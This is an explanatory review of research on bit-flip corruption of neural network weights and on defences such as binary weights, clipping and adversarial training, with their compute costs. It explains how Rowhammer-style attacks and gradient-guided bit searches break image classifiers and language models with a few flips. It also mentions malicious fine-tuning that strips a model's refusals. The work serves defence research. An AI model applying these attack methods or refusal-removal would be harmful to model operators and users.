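# Adversarial training and fine-tuning as defences against corrupted weights in very large models, and what they cost

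## How stored weights get corrupted, and how training might help

A neural network turns an input into an output through many multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights, and training sets their values. A small image classifier has a few million weights, while a large language model, which writes text by predicting one word or word fragment at a time, has billions. After training, the weights normally stay fixed. The computer copies them from a file into memory and uses them for every request. If some of them change, the outputs can change too, and many installations never compare the weights in memory with the originals.

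Weight corruption is any unwanted change to a model's stored weights, whether a hardware fault or a person causes it. A deliberate change is a parameter-level attack, unlike the better-known attacks through a model's inputs. Operators can protect weights without altering the model by using error-correcting memory, checksums and backup copies. Researchers can also train the model beforehand so that later damage does less harm, or fine-tune it (train it further on a comparatively small dataset) to move or undo the damage. Training a very large model is expensive, so the case for these defences depends on how much computation, memory and storage the extra training needs, how much delay it causes, and how much robustness it adds.

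### What one bit flip does to a weight

Memory stores each weight as a sequence of bits. A bit flip changes a stored 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0, and its effect depends on the number format. Developers of large models commonly use bfloat16, a 16-bit format with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent (a power of two) and seven for the mantissa (the digits that give precision). A model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 GB in this format.

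To save space, many operators quantise the model, which means storing its weights in fewer bits. They usually store each weight as an 8-bit integer (INT8), along with a scale that many weights share. If *w* is the weight and *s* the scale, the stored integer is *q* = round(*w*/*s*), kept between −128 and 127, and the running model uses *s* × *q* in place of *w*. *Rotated Robustness* (Liu and Chen, 2026) uses a separate scale for each output channel of a layer, while *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (Wang, Larson and colleagues, 2026) uses one scale for a whole weight matrix.

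A weight of 0.05 stored in INT8 with a scale of 0.01 has the code 5. In the standard representation of signed integers, the top bit counts for −128 and the other seven for 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, so 5 is stored as 00000101. If the top bit flips, the code becomes 10000101, which is −128 + 5 = −123, and the weight changes from 0.05 to −1.23.

In bfloat16, the weight 0.5 is stored as 2⁻¹. The format adds 127 to the exponent, so the exponent bits hold 126, or 01111110. Flipping the top exponent bit gives 11111110, which is 254, and the weight becomes 2²⁵⁴⁻¹²⁷ = 2¹²⁷, about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

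| Format | Weight before | Bit that flips | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| INT8, scale 0.01 | 0.05 | lowest | 0.04 |
| INT8, scale 0.01 | 0.05 | top | −1.23 |
| bfloat16 | 0.5 | lowest mantissa bit | about 0.504 |
| bfloat16 | 0.5 | sign | −0.5 |
| bfloat16 | 0.5 | top exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

Most flips are thus harmless in either format, but the damage from the worst ones differs enormously between the two. An INT8 code stays within its range whichever bit flips, which Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026) give in *TFL* as a reason why quantised models usually take more flips to break. With the scale that Wang and colleagues use (the largest weight in the matrix divided by 127), a flip of the top bit moves a weight by just over the size of that largest weight, so the error is large but bounded. The bound holds only while the scale is intact. The scale is itself a floating-point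 number in memory, and a flip in its exponent would multiply every weight that shares it. Liu and Chen's simulated attacker cannot write to the scales, and many INT8 results need to be read with that restriction in mind.

### Faults that nobody intends

Cosmic radiation and running a chip at too low a voltage can both flip random bits in memory. Researchers describe these errors by the bit error rate, the fraction of stored bits that flip.

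In large computing centres, chance bit flips seldom reach the model. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) examined 855 days of logs from a University of Illinois system with 1,168 NVIDIA A40, A100 and H100 GPUs, the kind of processor that runs most large models. Single flips do not appear in the study's counts because the memory's error correction fixes them automatically. Double flips within one protected block, which the hardware can detect but not correct, were rare. GPU memory ran more than 30 times longer between errors than the rest of the GPU hardware, and when a double flip occurred, the GPU could replace the faulty row of memory with a spare. However, one uncontained memory error continued for 17 days because no monitoring prompted a reset. Overall, these data give little reason to harden a model against chance flips on well-run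 data-centre machines. The case for hardening is stronger on cheap or low-voltage devices without error correction.

Faulty calculation during training is probably the greater accidental danger to large models. In silent data corruption, a processor produces a wrong result without raising any error, and that result can then feed into the next update of the weights. *TrainSDC* (2026) cites an estimate by the team behind Google's Gemini models that such events could affect training at their scale every one to two weeks. Many of them do little harm. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), most models fine-tuned on machines with real defects performed about as well as models from a healthy machine. On some of the faulty machines, though, the loss (the measure of error that training tries to reduce) suddenly spiked, and in some cases that ruined the weights completely.

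### Rowhammer and what it has done on real machines

A parameter-level attack on a model in use needs a way to change the weights in memory, and the best-studied one is Rowhammer. DRAM, the main memory of computers and GPUs, stores each bit as an electric charge in a tiny cell, and the cells sit in tightly packed rows. Accessing one row very frequently makes charge leak from the rows beside it, which can flip bits there even though no program has written to them. Someone who can run a program on a shared machine may therefore be able to alter another user's data. Memory makers defend against this by refreshing at-risk rows more often and using error-correcting codes.

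Rowhammer has been known to affect the memory of ordinary processors (CPUs) for more than a decade, and it also affects newer generations. The strongest published attack on DDR4 memory produced up to about 550,000 bit flips per gigabyte. In September 2025, researchers from ETH Zurich and Google presented Phoenix, an attack on the newer DDR5 that worked on 15 memory devices made by SK Hynix, according to SecurityWeek's *Rowhammer Attack Demonstrated Against DDR5*. The Hacker News' *RowHammer Attack* (2025) quotes the Zurich group as saying it had proved that the error correction built into DDR5 chips does not stop Rowhammer. Guo and colleagues, who studied language models, report carrying out their chosen flips on DDR3 and DDR4 modules.

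GPU memory looked much safer until recently. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reported the first bit flips on a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA A6000 with its error correction switched off. The attack produced only eight flips, but a single flip was enough to lower the accuracy of each of five well-known image classifiers by 56% to 80%. These damaging flips changed the top exponent bit of weights stored in FP16, an older 16-bit format with a five-bit exponent. Flipping that bit turns 0.5 into 32,768.

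NVIDIA advised switching error correction on, which was sound advice against eight flips. The code on these cards corrects one flip in each 16-byte block and detects two, but three or more can lead it to "correct" the block to a wrong value. A year later, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reported between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four NVIDIA workstation cards with error correction off. At the upper figure, about one bit in 22,000, some flips share a block, and the tests found 387 double flips and two triple flips that the code could not have corrected. With error correction on, the A6000 had an uncorrectable error about once an hour, and the attack could still give an ordinary program full control of the host computer. *NVIDIA GPUThor Rowhammer Security Guidance* (2026), a notice from OSG, a consortium that pools computing for research, reports that NVIDIA still considers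 error correction worth enabling, but not a complete protection by itself.

The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* points out that a triple bit flip can leave a wrong weight with no error message if the error-correcting code miscorrects it. An intruder who controls the host can also overwrite the weights directly, and a model that withstands ten or a hundred bit flips is not protected against that.

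All four cards use GDDR6 memory. The GPUs that train and serve the largest models mostly use high-bandwidth memory (HBM) instead, and the researchers found no flips in it. That is only partly reassuring, because GDDR6 also had no known flips before 2025.

Much of the research on language models simulates hardware attacks by changing a bit in software and measuring the result. Wang and colleagues state that their study does not cover carrying out the attack on physical hardware. Such a simulation is a fair test of how the model reacts to damage, but it can overstate the attacker's reach, because it allows any bit to be flipped, whereas a Rowhammer attacker can flip only bits in weak memory cells. The higher flip rates of 2026 narrow this difference but do not remove it.

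Some attackers can change a model's weights without a memory fault. An insider with write access to the model file can edit it, and anyone who downloads a model with public weights can retrain it, for instance to remove its refusal of dangerous requests (malicious fine-tuning). A bit-flip attacker changes a few weights, some by a huge amount, while retraining typically makes small changes to many weights, in a direction that the attacker's data determine. There is little reason to expect that a model trained to tolerate bit flips will resist malicious fine-tuning.

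### How an attacker ranks the bits

Targeted bit flips are the few that an attacker chooses for the damage they do, and finding them takes a search. *Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) introduced the standard method, progressive bit search. It raises the loss using the same gradients that training uses to lower it. A weight's gradient is how fast the loss rises or falls as that weight changes, so, to a first approximation, changing the weight by Δ*w* changes the loss by the gradient times Δ*w*. Suppose the top-bit flip from the INT8 example changes each of two weights by −1.28. The predicted rise in loss is 0.64 if the weight's gradient is −0.5, but only about 0.001 if its gradient is −0.001.

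The approximation is reliable only for small changes, and flipping a top bit is a large one. The search therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist candidates. In each layer, it flips bits in the weights with the steepest gradients and measures the actual loss. It then compares the most damaging flip from each layer, keeps the worst, and repeats the procedure on the damaged model. The whole search runs on a copy of the model before anyone touches the real machine.

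In 2019, Rakin and colleagues applied the search to ResNet-18, a standard image classifier whose weights took up 93 million bits. Flipping thirteen of those bits reduced its accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, which is no better than guessing among the test's thousand categories. Flipping a hundred bits at random reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point.

Much larger models proved no safer. In *AttentionBreaker*, Das, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) flipped three of the roughly 64 billion bits in LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, a language model with 8 billion weights stored in INT8. Its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 67.3% to 0%. Guessing among MMLU's four options would score about 25%, so a score of zero suggests that the model had stopped giving usable answers. *SBFA* (2025), by the same three researchers as *TFL*, reports near-zero accuracy in several language models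 after one bit flip.

Results of this sort are easy to over-generalise, because a model that looks sturdy under one search method may be fragile under another. Wang and colleagues used several search methods to pick 64 bits each in three language models, then flipped the bits one at a time. On Mistral-7B, 62 of the 64 bits that AttentionBreaker's method picked each cut accuracy on MMLU questions by at least half. On Gemma-2-2B, none of that method's bits cut accuracy by even a tenth, but progressive bit search found three that cut it by at least half. On Llama-2-7B, progressive bit search found none that damaging. The choice of search method therefore matters for every defence whose strength is reported as a number of flips.

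A single random bit flip almost never disrupts a language model, but many random flips can. *Invisible Hands* (Almalky, Wang and colleagues, 2025) states that corrupting random bits does not disrupt language models. However, when Liu and Chen flipped three bits in every 10,000 of a small language model's main weights, the damage was catastrophic in 26 of 500 trials. In the failures they traced, one flip was enough to reproduce the collapse. If every failure had such a cause, the 5.2% failure rate at that bit error rate would imply about 180 critical bits in the whole model. A search finds the critical bits that a random flip nearly always misses. The 5.2% does not estimate how often models fail in service, because the bit error rate in this experiment was about seven times the worst that GPUThor produced.

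Almalky and colleagues estimate that computing the gradients for the search takes about 68 GB of memory for LLaMA-3-8B, including 16 GB for the weights, and about 108 GB for a model of 13 billion weights. Das and colleagues designed their method to avoid recomputing gradients after each flip, because they consider that prohibitive for the largest models. An attacker runs the search once per model, but a defender who wants to train against the attack has to run some version of it repeatedly.

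### Hardening, repair and the evidence for them

Hardening is training a model before deployment so that later weight corruption harms it less. A simple method is to flip random bits during training, so that the network can learn to work with imperfect weights. Adversarial training on weights instead searches at each step for a damaging change, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss under that change. The aim is to find weights *w* that minimise the largest value of L(*w* + *δ*), where L is the loss and *δ* ranges over the corruptions the model should withstand, such as all sets of at most three bit flips.

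Adversarial training could plausibly work because a network can often do the same task with many different settings of its weights, and some of those settings depend less than others on any single weight. But no training run can check every set of bit flips to find the most damaging one, since a model with 64 billion bits has about 4 × 10³¹ possible sets of three flips. Training has to rely on a search like the attacker's, usually one that uses less compute, and the model learns to withstand the flips that this search finds.

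Repair means returning a model to correct behaviour after its weights have been corrupted. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, do this during training by watching for suspicious updates and recomputing the latest step when they find one, which worked on models of up to 1.3 billion weights. *BitFlipScope* (2025) tries to locate the damage in finished language models before undoing it. The obvious alternative for a finished model is to load a clean copy of the file, so repair by fine-tuning seems worthwhile mainly where no trusted copy exists or where the same memory cells keep failing.

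For any defence, the first thing to check is clean accuracy (accuracy when no weight has been corrupted), because a model can resist corruption and still be useless. A network that always gives the same answer, for example, would be almost impossible to damage. A hardened model should be compared with an otherwise identical model that had the same amount of ordinary training, because extra training can raise accuracy by itself and hide a loss caused by hardening. A repaired model should also be compared with the original, and not only on the data used to repair it.

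The natural measure of robustness to targeted flips is the number of flips an attacker needs to cause a stated harm, such as halving the accuracy, measured before and after the defence with the same search. This number is only an upper limit, since a better search might need fewer flips. For random flips, the measure is the bit error rate at which accuracy falls, together with how often a trial fails badly. The failure rate is needed because an average can hide rare failures. An average over Liu and Chen's 500 trials, for example, would have given little idea of the 26 that collapsed.

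A security claim depends on whether the defence withstands an attacker who knows how it works, which is also the hardest test. Liu and Chen separate three levels of knowledge: an attacker who flips bits blindly, one who has the deployed weights and their gradients but not the details of the defence, and one who has everything. Many defences look strong against the first two. Das and colleagues report that AttentionBreaker gets around existing bit-flip defences for transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Against a hardened model, an informed attacker would run a new search on the hardened weights with a larger budget than the training had, or attack stored numbers that the training never corrupted, such as the scales. If a model is repaired after an attack, the attacker can wait for the repair to finish and attack again.

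## Training with binary or clustered weights: the 2020 experiments on image classifiers

He, Rakin and colleagues (2020), whose group had published progressive bit search the year before, made the first well-known attempt to harden networks against targeted bit flips. *Defending and Harnessing the Bit-Flip Based Adversarial Weight Attack* proposed two ways of training an image classifier so that no single flip can change a weight very much. Binarisation-aware training gives each weight only two possible values. Piece-wise clustering keeps 8-bit weights but adds a penalty during training that pulls them towards two typical values. These methods don't count as adversarial training on weights because they don't search for damaging flips during training.

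### Why smaller changes do less damage

The attack logs in the paper's code repository, *BFA* by elliothe, show the kind of damage the defence has to prevent. In one attack, a single bit flip changed the stored integer for an 8-bit weight in MobileNet-V2, a compact image classifier, from −41 to 87. Accuracy on ImageNet, a test with a thousand categories, fell from 71.1% to 0.2%. The largest weight in a layer sets the scale for all of that layer's stored integers, so one unusually large weight makes every top-bit flip in the layer more damaging.

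Suppose the largest weight in a layer is 1.27 and the average size is 0.1. The scale is then 0.01, and a top-bit flip changes a weight by 1.28, nearly thirteen times the average. If every weight were either −0.1 or +0.1, a flip would change it by 0.2, twice the average. For the same gradient, the attacker's first-order estimate of the rise in loss would be less than a sixth as large. The corrupted weight would also be no larger in size than the others, so the attacker would have to combine many flips to outweigh the correct weights.

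### How binarisation-aware training works

Ordinary training makes many tiny adjustments, and a weight that can only be +0.1 or −0.1 cannot take them. The training program therefore keeps a full-precision copy of every weight and derives the binary one from it. Each step goes as follows:

1. The program replaces each full-precision weight *w* with *s* × sign(*w*), where *s* is a scale that the whole layer shares, typically the average size of its weights.
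2. It runs a batch of images through the network with the binary weights and computes the loss.
3. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the binary weights. The sign function is flat everywhere except at zero, so its true derivative would pass no information back to *w*. The program ignores that derivative and applies the gradient to *w* as if the rounding had not happened, a shortcut known as the straight-through estimator.
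4. It makes the usual small update to *w*, and the next step begins again from the new value.

If *w* is 0.035 and each update lowers it by 0.01, the forward pass still uses +*s* after the first three updates. The fourth takes *w* to −0.005, and the forward pass then uses −*s*. When training ends, the developer discards the full-precision copy and keeps the signs and scales. By then the network has learned to do its task with binary weights, which it would not have done if the developer had only rounded the weights after training.

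### How clustering works

Piece-wise clustering is a looser version of the same idea. In squared form, the quantity that training minimises becomes

L + λ Σ [ Σ₊ (*w* − *m*₊)² + Σ₋ (*w* − *m*₋)² ]

The outer sum runs over the layers. Within each layer, Σ₊ runs over the positive weights, whose average is *m*₊, and Σ₋ runs over the negative weights, whose average is *m*₋. The coefficient λ sets the strength of the penalty relative to the ordinary loss L, and the published code uses 0.001.

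If *m*₊ is 0.1, a weight of 1.27 adds about 1.37 to the sum, while a weight of 0.02 adds 0.0064. The penalty therefore acts mainly on the outliers, although it also pushes very small weights away from zero. If training reduces the layer's largest weight from 1.27 to 0.32, the 8-bit scale shrinks with it, and a top-bit flip changes a weight by about 0.32 instead of 1.28. That change is still larger than in the binary network, so the protection is probably weaker. In *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness*, Stutz, Schiele and colleagues (2021) later combined weight clipping, a hard limit on weight size, with training on random and adversarial bit errors.

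### The original results and their price

He et al. tested the defences on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, where random guessing would score 10%. They ran progressive bit search until accuracy fell below 11% and counted the bit flips. ResNet-20 with binary weights took 19.3 times as many flips as the undefended 8-bit version, and VGG-11 took 480.1 times as many.

*T-BFA*, a follow-up by the same group (Rakin, He and colleagues, 2020), gives 28 flips for the undefended ResNet-20, so the binary version must have needed about 540. ResNet-20 has only 0.27 million weights. If all of them were binary, the attacker had to flip about one bit in 500, compared with one in 77,000 in the undefended network. VGG-11 is far larger, with 132 million weights by the same paper's count, which probably contributed to its greater gain. Each output of a wide layer is a sum of many terms,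 so one wrong sign matters little.

Both methods lowered clean accuracy. *T-BFA* reports 91.9% for the undefended ResNet-20, 91.29% with clustering and 88.24% with binary weights. The loss of 3.7 percentage points with binary weights is not trivial on ten easy categories, since it raises the share of misclassified images from 8.1% to 11.8%.

### Attacks that aim for a particular wrong answer

The 2019 search is untargeted, so the attacker doesn't choose which wrong answers replace the correct ones. *T-BFA* uses the same search to lower the loss on an answer the attacker chooses. The attacker can send every image to one category, send one category's images to another, or send one category's images to another while trying to keep the remaining images correctly classified. As in 2019, the attacker has the weights, the gradients and some test images.

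| ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Flips to send all images to one category | Flips to send one category to another | Flips for the same, sparing other images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, no defence | 91.9% | 5.2 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| 8-bit, clustered | 91.29% | 5.6 | 3.0 | 8.6 |
| Binary | 88.24% | 35.5 | 17 | 16 |

These attacks changed the predicted class of at least 97.8% of the intended images in every case. The third kind was not very stealthy on such a small network, since overall accuracy still fell to between 66% and 73%.

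Sending every image to one category reduces accuracy to 10%, the same harm the untargeted attack was meant to cause. The new attack did this with 35.5 flips against the binary network and 5.2 against the undefended one, compared with about 540 and 28 for the untargeted attack. The binary network therefore took 6.8 times as many flips as the undefended one, down from 19.3 times. Clustering gave almost no protection against this form of the attack. When the goal was to send one category to another, the clustered network took fewer flips than the undefended one.

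The difference comes from how a classifier chooses its answer. Its last layer computes a score for each category, which is a weighted sum of the features that earlier layers found in the image, and the highest score wins. An untargeted attack has to move each image away from its own correct category, so a flip that causes cat images to be misclassified may have little effect on truck images. An attacker who wants everything labelled "truck" needs only to raise the truck score. In ResNet-20 the features entering the last layer are never negative, so changing one of the truck weights from −*s* to +*s* raises the truck score for any image in which that feature is present, and the effects of several such flips add up. Consistent with this, over 90% of the flips in the every-image attack were in the last layer.

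ResNet-20's last layer has 64 weights for each category. If that layer is binary and about half of a category's weights are negative, about 32 flips would make them all positive, which is close to the measured 35.5. The match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that limiting the size of each change gave so little protection here because a few dozen small changes in the last layer were enough.

When Rakin and colleagues ruled out all flips in the last layer, every version of the attack still succeeded with fewer than 30 extra flips. They also consider 36 flips, roughly what the every-image attack needed against the binary network, to be practical on a real machine. The defence had not been trained on the 2019 attack, but its reported strength rested on that attack's search, which turned out to be a poor way of causing even the harm it was designed for.

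### Clustering on a harder task

Independent researchers also tested clustering. In *Targeted Attack Against Deep Neural Networks via Flipping Limited Weight Bits*, Bai, Wu and colleagues (2021) wanted to make a classifier mislabel one chosen image without changing its other answers. They considered only the last-layer weights for the correct category and the desired one. They treated every bit in those weights as an unknown that could be 0 or 1, capped the number of changes, and solved for all the bits at once instead of flipping them one by one.

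They trained 8-bit ResNets with a clustering coefficient of 0.001 and attacked 1,000 images from each dataset. On CIFAR-10, clustering raised the average number of flips from 5.57 to 18.93 and lowered clean accuracy from 92.16% to 91.01%. On ImageNet, the average rose from 7.37 to 51.11, but clean accuracy fell from 69.50% to 63.62%. The attack succeeded on every image, with and without clustering, on both datasets.

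Here clustering makes an attack take about three to seven times as much effort, but the attack still succeeds. Clustering also lowers accuracy on ImageNet by nearly six points, which is a large loss. That is about five times the loss on the ten-category task, so results on small test sets can make the loss from this defence look smaller than it is.

Bai and colleagues also tried doubling the width of the networks. This improved clean accuracy to 94.29% and 71.35%, but the attack needed only 8.79 and 8.48 flips. Clustering made the networks more robust than extra width did.

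Since these targeted attacks concentrate on the last layer, another option is to change how that layer represents its answers. *Improving Robustness Against Stealthy Weight Bit Flip Attacks by Output Code* (Ozdenizci, 2022) gives each category a code spread over several outputs, then fine-tunes the existing weights to match. This defence, too, was designed around one kind of attack, in which the attacker targets some images while trying not to change how others are classified. On ResNet-50, such attacks needed up to 20 times as many bit flips as on an undefended network and up to five times as many as on a clustered one.

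### RA-BNN and the sign-flip attack

The original group next set out to recover the accuracy lost by using binary weights. *RA-BNN* (Rakin, Yang and colleagues, 2021) makes both the weights and the activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next, binary. A large error can't travel through the network at full size because the next layer always receives one of two values. Such networks are normally inaccurate, so the method adds channels (parallel feature detectors) to each layer and learns during training how many each layer needs.

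On ImageNet, 5,000 untargeted bit flips cut a standard fully binary network's accuracy from 51.9% to 4.3%, while the widened one fell only from 60.9% to 37.1%. This robustness is impressive, but even before the flips the widened network was less accurate than an ordinary 8-bit ResNet-18, which scores just under 70%.

In *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025) got very different results with a much simpler attack that uses no images or gradients. Its basic version picks the weights with the largest absolute values in a network's first few layers and reverses their signs. In convolutional networks, it flips at most one weight per kernel (a small grid of weights that detects one visual feature), because a second flip in the same kernel can partly cancel the first.

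They built a binarised ResNet-18 using the *RA-BNN* recipe and attacked it this way. One flip removed 0.14% of its accuracy, three removed 60.71%, five removed 90.35% and ten removed 96.50%. These are shares of the original accuracy, so a network that began at 60% would fall to about 6% after five flips.

The gap between five flips and 5,000 is too large to explain by the choice of dataset, and it suggests that the two attacks hit different parts of the network. Galil and colleagues pick weights by size, but in a fully binary layer all the weights that share a scale are equally large. The damaging flips may have landed in a layer that was not binary, since many binary networks keep the first layer in a finer format, or in channels with unusually large scales. The short appendix on this experiment gives only the accuracy losses, which are not enough to tell. If the flips hit unbinarised weights,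 the result is more a reason to worry about those weights than an argument against binary ones, but the deployed network is just as vulnerable either way.

### What a binary language model would require

The tests of binary weights described so far are on image classifiers, mostly small ones, but the reasoning behind them partly applies to language models. Galil and colleagues also attacked Qwen3-30B-A3B, a language model with 30 billion floating-point weights. Flipping two chosen signs reduced its score on 50 mathematics questions from 78% to 0%, whereas flipping 27 random signs in the same part of the model left it at 70%. Flipping a single chosen exponent bit was enough to reduce the score of any of the three language models they tested to zero. A binary weight has no exponent, and its magnitude is no larger than that of its neighbours, so both kinds of damage would be much harder to cause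 inside the binary layers.

Binary layers are hard to obtain in a large language model. Rounding a finished model's weights to their signs would turn 0.5 and 0.01 into the same number, and with billions of weights rounded this way, the model would stop working. The developer would have to train it with binary weights in the forward pass, either from the beginning or through a long second training. Training would save no memory on weights, because the full-precision copy has to stay until the end, and training from scratch is the most expensive form of hardening. The finished model would be much smaller, though, since 8 billion binary weights take up 1 GB plus the scales, instead of 16 GB in bfloat16.

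Slightly more than one bit per weight may be enough to match the protection of binary weights. In *T-BFA*, a ResNet-20 with 2-bit weights had 90.3% clean accuracy, and an attack needed 37.6 flips to make it send every image to one category, about the same as for the binary network. Under the paper's rounding rule, a 2-bit weight can only be −1, 0 or 1 times the scale, so this network was in effect ternary. Some developers already train language models with ternary weights to save memory and energy. However, two bits can encode four values, and the unused one is −2 times the scale, so a flip can turn a weight of 0 into a value that training never produced.

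The protection did not extend to the formats operators commonly use for finished language models. Attacking the same ResNet-20 took 4.4 flips with 4-bit weights, fewer than the 6.0 with 8-bit weights. An operator who compresses a model to 4 bits to save memory therefore can't assume it will become harder to attack.

A model trained with binary or ternary weights would still keep its scales, its normalisation weights and often its embedding and output layers in 16-bit floating point. These numbers make up a tiny to moderate share of the model, but they remain vulnerable to exponent flips. A developer would have to protect them separately, for example with checksums or spare copies, for the robustness of the binary layers to help much.

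## Training against worst-case bit flips: the 2021 study by Stutz and colleagues

Unlike training with binary or clustered weights, adversarial training on weights searches for damaging flips at every step. In 2021 Stutz and colleagues published the fullest trial of it, on image classifiers with about 1 to 12 million weights. Those networks are tiny by today's standards, but the study is still useful because it tested adversarial training and two methods that need much less computation against the same attacks, so it can be used to estimate how much the search itself adds.

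The group initially wanted to save energy. On-chip memory needs less power at low voltage, but some of its cells then fail and flip bits. A network that tolerated flips in 1% of its bits would let that memory use roughly 30% less energy. Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues therefore trained networks on random flips in *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators* (2020). The 2021 study added flips chosen by an attacker, even though He and colleagues had concluded a year earlier that training on such flips was not a promising defence.

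### The objective and one training step

Let *v* be the 8-bit integers that store the weights *w*, and *v*′ a corrupted version of them. Training looks for

min over *w* of the average of [ max over *v*′ of L(*v*′) ]

where *v*′ may differ from *v* in at most ε bits in total, and in at most one bit of any single weight. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the defender's. The limit of one flip per weight is there mainly to make the search simpler, and it costs an attacker little, since the top bit does most of the damage anyway.

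The training program can only approximate the inner maximum with a search. For the main CIFAR-10 network ε was 160, and one step goes like this:

1. The program cuts every weight back to a fixed range, such as −0.05 to 0.05, and rounds the results to 8-bit integers.
2. It flips a random number of bits, from none to 160. Without this start, the loss on a network that already works well is close to zero, and its gradient is a poor guide.
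3. It runs a batch of images through the damaged network and moves the weights in the direction that raises the loss. It first divides each layer's gradient by that layer's largest entry, so that no layer dominates.
4. The weights have now all moved a little, which no set of 160 flips could achieve. The program therefore keeps the 160 largest changes and resets all the other weights. In each weight it keeps, only the highest changed bit stays changed. This is the projection.
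5. It repeats the gradient move and the projection until it has done ten rounds.
6. It computes the loss on the damaged network once more and applies that gradient to the clean, full-precision weights. It then throws the damaged copy away.

Suppose a weight's code is 5, or 00000101, and the gradient step takes it to 100, or 01100100. Three bits have changed, and the projection keeps only the change to the highest, which is worth 64. This gives 01000101, or 69. If the change from 5 to 69 is not among the 160 largest, the weight goes back to 5.

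This search can drop a flip that looked good in an earlier round, whereas progressive bit search, an older method, keeps every flip it makes.

The training needed two precautions to work. The flips start only after the clean network's loss falls below 1.75 (random guessing among ten categories gives about 2.3). The program also limits each entry of the final gradient to between −0.05 and 0.05, because the loss on damaged weights can be ten or a hundred times the clean loss, and a single update based on so large a loss could wreck the network.

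### Two cheaper methods

The cutting-back in the first step is called weight clipping, and it is a defence in its own right. Smaller weights alone don't explain why it helps. If every weight in a network shrinks by the same factor, the errors caused by bit flips shrink in proportion, so the network is no more robust than before.

Stutz and colleagues argue that clipping works by forcing the network to use more of its weights. The training loss rewards confident answers, which require the right category to score far above the rest. For example, if a score has to reach 6 and every feature feeding into it has the value 1, an unclipped layer might get there with one weight of 4 and twenty of 0.1. A top-bit flip in the large weight changes it by about 4, removing two-thirds of the score. If no weight may exceed 0.1, the layer needs sixty weights of 0.1, and a top-bit flip in one of them changes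 the score by only about a sixtieth.

Stutz and colleagues tested this explanation by using label smoothing, which trains the network towards 90% confidence in the right answer instead of 100%. Under 1% random bit flips, a clipped network's test error (the share of test images it misclassifies) rose from 13.08% to 29.40%. This is good evidence that the benefit of clipping depends on training the network to produce large scores. Clipping too tightly can therefore do harm. At a limit of 0.025, the CIFAR-10 network could no longer reach high confidence, and its error without flips rose from 4.32% to 7.10%.

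The second method is random bit error training. Each step computes the loss on the clean weights and again after flipping each bit with a fixed probability, without searching for the most damaging flips, and uses both gradients. On CIFAR-10, 1% random flips gave a test error of 32.05% for a network with neither defence, 8.93% with clipping at 0.1, and 7.41% with both clipping and random training. Setting a separate clipping limit for each layer lowered the last figure to 6.36%. Most of the reduction in error came from clipping alone. The 1% flip rate is around 220 times the highest rate produced by the 2026 attack on graphics cards.

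Some of the gain involved no trade-off. In a clipped network with 4-bit weights, rounding each weight to the nearest integer instead of cutting off the fraction reduced the error at a random bit-flip rate of 0.05% from 90.40% to 5.75%. The two versions were almost equally accurate before the flips, so a developer who checked only clean accuracy would have missed the difference.

### How many passes each step takes

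A training pass is one forward and one backward computation on a batch, and nearly all the cost of training lies in these passes.

| Method | Passes per step | Use of the passes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, with or without clipping | 1 | update |
| Random bit error training | 2 | one clean, one damaged |
| Adversarial training | 11 | ten to search, one to update |
| The same, with a clean pass added | 12 | ten to search, two to update |

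The count of 11 passes is based on the settings Stutz and colleagues report for their adversarial runs, which use only the loss on the damaged weights. Their pseudocode also includes a clean pass, which would make it 12. The training therefore takes at least eleven times as much computation as ordinary training, which is inconvenient for a small classifier but a much bigger problem for a model with billions of weights.

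Based on the number of passes, random training should take twice as long as training with clipping alone, but it took about three times as long because the group had not optimised the code that flips the bits.

Progressive bit search would have been too slow for this training. As Stutz and colleagues ran it, each round took one to two seconds and made five flips, so finding 160 flips would take 32 to 64 seconds. With one such search at each of the roughly 98,000 steps of their CIFAR-10 training, the searches alone would take 36 to 72 days. The new search took 0.15 to 0.2 seconds per round however many flips it allowed, so ten rounds at each step add up to about two days.

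### Results on CIFAR-10

For the final test, Stutz and colleagues attacked each network 80 times, using 100 rounds of search instead of ten. Some attacks only tried to raise the loss, while others tried to make the network assign every image to one chosen category. The attacks targeted either the whole network or particular layers. The attacker knew the weights, the gradients and the details of the quantisation, and chose the flips using 100 images. The table gives the highest error any attack caused on 9,000 other images.

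| Training | No flips | 160 flips | 320 flips | 480 flips | 640 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 4.89% | 91.18% | 91.18% | 91.18% | 91.18% |
| Clipping | 5.34% | 20.48% | 60.76% | 79.12% | 83.93% |
| Clipping and random flips | 5.42% | 14.66% | 33.86% | 54.24% | 80.36% |
| Clipping and adversarial flips | 5.54% | 15.20% | 26.22% | 55.06% | 77.43% |

The network has 5.5 million weights, or about 44 million bits, so 320 flips change one bit in 137,000. These flips make the undefended network useless, while the adversarially trained one still classifies almost three-quarters of the images correctly. Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by only 0.65 percentage points, far less than binary weights do on the same dataset.

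At 320 flips, clipping alone reduces error by 30 points. Adding adversarial training reduces it by another 35, while adding random training instead reduces it by another 27 and needs two passes per step rather than eleven. The adversarial search therefore accounts for about 8 points of the reduction at 320 flips and 3 points at 640. At 160 and 480 flips, random training does slightly better. Every adversarially trained network in the study also had clipping, so the results don't show how well the search would work without it.

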